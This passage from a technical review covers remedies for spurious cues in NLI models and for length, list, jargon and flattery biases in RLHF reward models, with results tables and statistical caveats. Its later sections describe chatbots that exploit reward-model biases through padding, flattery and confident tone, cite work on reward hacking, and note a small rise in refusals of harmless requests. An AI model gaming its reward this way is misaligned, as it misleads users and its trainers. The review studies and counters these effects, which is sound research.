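More varied human-written data helped too. When Liu and colleagues trained the base-size RoBERTa on all four NLI datasets instead of MultiNLI alone, its HANS score rose from 72.0 to 77.0 and its average on the other datasets from 62.0 to 63.4. One of the four is Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool existing models. This method doesn't require researchers to identify a cue, but it does require paying for nearly a million additional examples or finding existing ones.

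### Using both remedies

Yuxiang Wu, Matt Gardner and colleagues combined augmentation with a product of experts in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order, and trained it to make the hypothesis unlikely under the wrong labels. They then discarded every generated pair whose label had a probability of 0.95 or less under a RoBERTa-large model. The next filter checked the remaining pairs for cues, which were words and two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. After each batch, it found the 20 cues with the highest z-scores for each label and rejected new pairs that contained a cue tied to their own label.

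At first, this filter rejected about 85% of the pairs generated in the style of SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the dataset's cues. Adding its output unfiltered would have strengthened those cues. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further, lowering the probability of the words that caused rejections. In their filtered version of SNLI, the highest z-score fell from 436 to 17.5, still well above Gardner and colleagues' cut-off of about 5.

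They could then add the filtered pairs to the original dataset or filter the original as well. The table shows BERT's accuracy for MultiNLI, where either choice roughly doubled the training set.

| Training | MultiNLI (matched) | Hard MultiNLI (matched) | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Product of experts | 84.7% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Original data plus generated pairs | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
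| Filtered original plus generated pairs | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| Product of experts with original plus generated pairs | 85.4% | 80.0% | 68.8% |

On the hard items, the product of experts alone gained 1.7 points and the generated pairs alone gained 2.7. Together they gained 4.2, almost the sum. On HANS, they gained 9.0 and 8.2 points separately and 14.4 together. If both remedies had helped only on the same examples, the combined gain would have been closer to the larger separate gain. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI also rose slightly.

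The trade-off was less favourable on SNLI. Using both remedies with the filtered data raised accuracy on the hard items from 80.3% to 84.5%, but lowered it on the ordinary test set from 90.5% to 87.7%. Most of that loss came from the filtered data, since the product of experts scored 90.3% with the original data.

The figures for the product of experts are less reliable than the others, especially on HANS. Each comes from a single run, while the other HANS figures are averages of five runs. The method was also very sensitive to two settings, and Wu and colleagues searched 42 combinations of them separately for each test, including HANS. If 42 runs differ only by chance, the best will score about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Ordinary BERT's HANS score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so picking the best of 42 runs could add more than 5 points by chance. The result on the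 hard items is more reliable, because the researchers tuned on one set of hard items and reported scores on another.

The data experiments had better controls. When the researchers cut the filtered SNLI dataset from 928,000 pairs to 549,000, the size of the original SNLI, accuracy on the hard items fell only from 82.8% to 82.4%, 2 points above ordinary training. Accuracy was 80.8% when they instead added over three million pairs generated without the cue filter or the additional training of GPT-2. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing cues rather than from adding examples.

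Wu and colleagues also tested their method on Liu and colleagues' challenge sets, so it can be compared with simpler augmentation. Adding filtered pairs raised the average from 71.2 to 74.3, and filtering the original data too raised it to 75.4. In the earlier study, text swap had raised it from 72.4 to 73.6. On the test with exchanged sentences, however, text swap scored 86.8, while Wu and colleagues' method reached 83.1 at best. Their method also needed much more computation. For each dataset, training GPT-2 and generating the pairs took about 59 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

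The gains were smaller with stronger models. Averaged over five tests, the new data added 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge. ALBERT-xxlarge gained almost nothing on the hard MultiNLI items.

### Mixing representations

A more recent method borrows from both remedies. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep the training examples but mix their representations. They first train TinyBERT and treat the examples it gets wrong as the ones that break a shortcut. When the main model then trains on an example i that TinyBERT got right, it draws an example j with the same label that TinyBERT got wrong, and it predicts the label from

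z = (1 − λ) · h_i + λ · h_j,

where h_i and h_j are the model's representations of the two examples, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

Suppose example i is an entailment whose words all appear in the premise, and example j is one with little overlap. With λ = 0.3, the model has to predict "entailment" from a vector that is 70% i and 30% j. Mixing the two weakens overlap as a signal but keeps what they have in common. The researchers call this implicit data augmentation, but it adds no sentences, so it is closer to restriction.

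The table below compares the method, InterpoLL, with several earlier ones on BERT-base. The first three columns are based on five runs. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever labelled group of examples has the highest loss. Mixup augments the data by blending random pairs of examples and their labels, and LISA is a version that uses group labels to choose the pairs. The stress tests include irrelevant negations and spelling errors. The last column averages the results of models trained on six different tasks and tested on data from other sources.

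| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 69.3 |
| Product of experts, known cue | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% | – |
| Product of experts, weak model | 83.8% | 71.8% | 62.3% | 69.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 62.5% | – |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% | – |
| Mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | – | 69.4 |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | – | – |
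| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% | 72.4 |

The earlier methods gained between 7 and 10 points on HANS, whether they restricted the model or blended examples. On the stress tests, the restriction methods stayed within a point of ordinary training. On data from other sources, the two earlier methods in the table gained no more than 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with different code and fewer runs. A large gain on HANS is very weak evidence of how well a model will do on new data in general.

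InterpoLL improved all three but lost 0.3 points on MultiNLI. Korakakis and colleagues also applied it to eight larger models of different types, including RoBERTa-large, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, and HANS accuracy rose by between 4.4 and 6.6 points for each. T5 with 3 billion parameters went from 78.9% to 84.5%. These models date from 2018 to 2020. The researchers didn't apply the other remedies to them, so we can't tell whether InterpoLL's lead holds beyond BERT.

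Some of the paper's other results are reasons for caution. The gain depends on how λ is drawn, and three alternatives to the chosen range did much worse. The researchers also report that changing 5% of the training labels lowered ordinary BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 85% to 42%, while InterpoLL scored 65% with the changed labels. Such a large drop from so little noise is surprising and may indicate a problem in the training setup.

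The evidence that InterpoLL removes shortcuts from the representation is also weak. On Mendelson and Belinkov's measure of how easily a probe can extract a cue, overlap had a compression of 2.9 after ordinary training and 2.7 after InterpoLL, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. The results do suggest that InterpoLL avoids the increase in compression seen with other methods, where it reached 4.5 with confidence regularisation. But the table gives identical averages and standard deviations for two different methods on every cue, which looks like a copying error.

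### How much luck there is in one run

Chance alone can produce differences on HANS as large as many of these gains. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
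|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% | under 0.5 |
| HANS non-entailments, overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |

On average, two models gave the same label to 93% of the MultiNLI items, so nobody could have used the ordinary test score to identify the run that handled subjects and objects best.

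The number of runs a comparison needs follows from the standard deviation s. If each of two methods has n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n).

With s = 12 and five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points on the overlap items at two standard errors would take about 46 runs of each method. Scores on HANS as a whole vary less, because half of its items are entailments that almost every run gets right. With Wu and colleagues' standard deviation of 2.6 and three runs of each method, the standard error is 2.1 points. The 7.2-point gain on HANS from Liu and colleagues' product of experts is therefore probably real, while the 2.7-point gain from paraphrasing could be chance.

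A remedy can also make the results more variable. The standard deviation on HANS rose from 2.6 to 5.9 when Wu and colleagues added generated pairs. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with a product of experts three times, and the three models got 37%, 51% and 75% of the overlap non-entailments right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally reachable low points, some corresponding to the overlap rule and others to better rules. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether one can move from one model's weights to another's without passing through a region of high loss. Sorting the models by their accuracy on the overlap items gives essentially the same groups. A remedy could therefore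 raise the average by making good runs more common, without improving the runs that would have been good anyway. Reporting every run, rather than only the average, would show whether this happens.

### Equal data, equal effort and blind tuning

Running each method several times does not make a comparison fair if one method had more data or training. Liu and colleagues' augmented models saw twice as many examples as their restricted ones, so a fair comparison would either add an equal number of ordinary examples to the baseline's training set or cut the augmented set to the original size, as Wu and colleagues did. The methods should also make the same number of passes through the data. Total training time is worth comparing too. On MultiNLI, Korakakis and colleagues needed 4 hours for ordinary training, 5 for InterpoLL, 6 for a product of experts and 39 for the slowest method they tried.

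It also helps to know how well the model could have done without the cue, so Matton and colleagues trained a model on balanced data, as Clark and colleagues had done with random digits. Such a reference is rarely available for naturally occurring cues, so an untreated model with better pretraining is a more useful comparison. If that model does better than the remedy with similar resources, the remedy has little practical value.

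Researchers should choose settings without looking at the challenge set. Someone who knows what will go wrong can collect examples of it, but most challenge sets are meant to represent failures nobody has foreseen. Liu and colleagues found that selecting ordinary BERT models with development data from each test dataset, instead of from MultiNLI, raised scores by 0 to 2.5 points. The products of experts that Wu and colleagues and Clark and colleagues each tuned on their test sets show that scores are more sensitive to the strength of a remedy. One workable solution is to tune on a challenge set for one cue and report results on a set for another.

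### Testing for cues that nobody targeted

Every study above that used other tests besides HANS found side effects that HANS would have missed. But fixed challenge sets cover only known cues, and a model may start relying on a cue that none of them tests. The search in UNMASK, which has a language model propose patterns and then removes them from examples, could help find such cues. On MultiNLI it began with 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and a statistical filter narrowed these to ten.

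The final step measures how much each pattern affects the model, because a model may not use a pattern that is strongly correlated with a label in the data. Pairs with *always* or *every* in the premise and *never* or *no* in the hypothesis had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa reliably used this pattern. Large word overlap has a much weaker link to entailment, yet removing it lowered the models' probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 edited examples, and 94 still had the right label.

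They also used such edits to test whether a remedy had worked. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer on data balanced for the discovered patterns, reduced the effect of the patterns on BERT by 62%, compared with 52% for a product of experts. Yet it did not improve accuracy on HANS and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points, while the product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about one point. A possible explanation is that the retrained layer had become less confident about everything, so any edit would change its probabilities less. Causal tests like this one therefore need to be read alongside accuracy scores.

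The order reversed on CivilComments, where the main cues are mentions of particular groups of people. Accuracy on the group with the worst results was 59% for ordinary BERT, 66% with a product of experts and 72% with deep feature reweighting. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer is enough when the cue is a mention tied to one label, but not when, as in NLI, the cues are spread over three labels and depend on how two sentences relate. If so, no ranking of the methods based on NLI alone will carry over to other tasks.

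When an example contains several patterns, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

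## Length and style bias in reward models

A remedy that works for NLI may not work for reward models, where the cues are matters of style and there is often no single correct answer. A reward model gives a score to a chatbot's answer, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot. To build one, they show people a prompt with two answers, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the usual formula is

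P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that people choose A. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers helps predict the choices, whether or not it makes an answer better.

### Cues in the preference data

Length is the best-known cue. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time in a public collection of about 700,000 preference pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from another widely used collection. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Flattery is another cue. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of people's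 choices.

To measure the effect of length alone, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then shorten the result, so both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in length. On average, four reward models gave the longer version a higher score in 60.1% of 100 such pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%.

Training a chatbot on the scores magnifies this kind of error. In theory, the trained chatbot gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

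π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training and β controls how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. Suppose padding an answer raises its score by 0.5 and β is 0.1. Training then makes the padded version exp(5), or about 148, times more likely relative to the original than it was before.

### Adding preference pairs

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, balances cues without requiring anyone to identify them. It pairs prompts with answers to other prompts. For each original pair of answers, they drew two other pairs at random, giving four off-topic answers. They paired each original answer with each off-topic one and labelled the original as better, which made eight new pairs. They labelled the six possible pairs of off-topic answers as ties. Off-topic answers are about as likely as on-topic ones to be long or contain a list, so these cues don't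 predict the new labels.

They kept only new pairs that an ordinary reward model had judged poorly, leaving 2.4 million training pairs, including the originals. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Some of the gain may be due to the larger training set.

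A reward model could get all the new labels right just by checking whether an answer fits the prompt, and still choose the longer answer when both fit. The method still reduced reliance on length. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its picks averaged 2,992 characters with ordinary training and 1,770 with RRM. Liu and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen training answers. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to pick answers with this phrase, although the method did not specifically target it.

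Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted specific cues instead. For each cue, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, on test pairs that differ mainly in the cue.

| Cue | How often the model prefers the version with the cue | How often the model disagrees with people |
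|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The method worked well for jargon and vagueness. The models also chose longer answers less often, but there is little evidence that they got better at predicting when people would choose them. Before training, the models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these cues may have made agreement with people slightly worse. The training pairs always put the cue in the worse answer, which teaches a model that the cue is bad rather than irrelevant.

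RewardBench scores hardly changed, and training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by about 0.9 points. The study doesn't report whether training against one cue changed reliance on the others. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may be specific to its style.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of cues, such as RRM, from those that strengthen the link between quality and score, such as Crome. In Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model chooses which quality of an answer to edit, so nobody has to name a cue. Training on the edited answers and tied pairs raised RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

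Crome had less effect on length. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, answers from a chatbot trained with it were less than 4% shorter than those from one trained with an ordinary reward model. The chatbot's length-corrected win rate still rose from 52.4% to 59.9% on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The survey also notes, as a possible side effect, that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points when Crome was used to select answers.

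### Separating length from quality

The first restriction methods for reward models borrowed the product of experts from NLI. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) uses a small bias-only model to capture the effect of length on people's choices. Human judges preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. The study predates RewardBench and did not measure the effect on other cues.

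*ODIN* (2024) uses a single reward model with two outputs, or heads, whose sum predicts people's choices:

r = r_quality + r_length.

ODIN's training loss pushes the length head towards a high correlation with length and the quality head towards zero correlation. Developers discard the length head after training. Adding the two heads' scores during training is close to a product of experts, because it multiplies the odds that each head gives in the formula that predicts people's choices. Without the correlation penalty, though, the quality head could also learn to use length. ODIN brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero and kept most of its accuracy at predicting preferences.

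A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relation. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary reward model's scores rise with length at first but level off after about 100 tokens. They therefore used a small model to learn the shape of this curve and trained the reward model not to follow it. Accuracy at predicting preferences changed by less than a point, and the chatbots did better on AlpacaEval with shorter answers in all seven settings. This study, too, did not check other cues.

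Some newer methods don't depend on a measure of length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward model's score from a small number of non-negative factors. This weakened the score's correlation with length. It also raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.7 points, to about 60%, on the hardest part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive length or formatting. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine the score from the rest, and reports less sensitivity to both length and flattery.

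Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it, which raised RewardBench results by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. The correlation within a prompt matters more here because an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. With one of the five models, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

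*One Bias After Another* (2026) instead removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. In Lamparth and colleagues' test, this weakened the correlation between reward and length within prompts for all five models and gave better answers for all but one, a reward model from AllenAI. *One Bias After Another* also reports that an AllenAI model's correlation with length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on a newer version of RewardBench.

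*BiasReducer* (2026) points out that such edits apply a fixed correction to a bias named in advance. Shinoda and colleagues adjust the neurons linked to five biases at once, with a separate strength for each. Seven possible strengths per bias give 16,807 combinations, of which they tried 100.

Covering more cues is useful because the cues are related. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the post. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery. Their training runs with a length penalty didn't show this, but the only flattery they measured was whether the chatbot changed its answer when a user objected. The cue that became stronger in those runs was how confident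 the chatbot sounded, which none of the 30 studies they surveyed measured in the trained chatbot.

### Augmentation and restriction compared directly

A few studies have tried both remedies on the same problem. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN and with RRM. The first column of results shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

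| Reward model | AlpacaEval, corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN (restriction) | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM (augmentation) | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

On the corrected measure, both remedies did much better than ordinary training. RRM did better than ODIN on AlpacaEval but slightly worse on MT-Bench. The tied pairs contributed little, since RRM without them still scored 51.7% on the corrected measure.

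Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) found a much larger advantage for augmentation in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They rewrite answers at several lengths while keeping the content the same, and check whether the reward model's ranking changes. Suppose the model scores a 300-word answer A above a 100-word answer B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to 100 words. They then add B and the shortened A as a training pair, with B labelled as better. They also add pairs of equal-length answers in which one has worse content. However, if shortening A removed useful detail, the ranking may have changed because of quality rather than length.

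With a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, this raised the corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, while ODIN lowered it to 12.2%. But the ODIN chatbot did worse than it had before reinforcement learning (17.0%), so Lamparth and colleagues suspect that this ODIN run may have failed. ODIN's result ranges from a gain of 15 points in one study to a loss of 7 in another, so it is hard to draw conclusions about restriction in general. Neither comparison reports the variation between runs, and neither tests for cues other than length.

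### When a longer answer is better

Length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good, unlike a meaningless marker planted in a dataset. When GPT-4o made answers longer without adding information, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. In ordinary preference data, however, the chosen answer is usually longer. The datasets differ, but one likely reason is that longer answers often contain more useful information. Removing the length cue completely would also remove this signal, and Schwartz and Stanovsky raised the same objection to full balancing.

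Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the cost. Balancing the training data for length and using ODIN both weakened the link between length and score. But both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. Their alternative keeps ODIN's length head and gives it a weight w that depends on the prompt x:

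r = r_quality + w(x) · r_length.

A request for a detailed explanation can then get a higher weight than a yes-or-no question. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each resulting chatbot to a baseline chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties. The baseline chatbot's answers averaged 261 tokens.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
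| Data balanced for length | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

The method that shortened answers least did best, but these are single runs, and GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers. Balancing also made the chatbot's answers much shorter than they were before reinforcement learning (198 tokens), so it probably overcorrected.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether a correction is merely too strong. If g is the strength of the reward model's reliance on length, one can train chatbots with

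r − c · g · length

for several values of c between 0 and 1, and measure the quality of their answers independently of the reward model. If a smaller value of c gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no value does, the correction has probably removed real information about quality, and adjusting its strength will not help.
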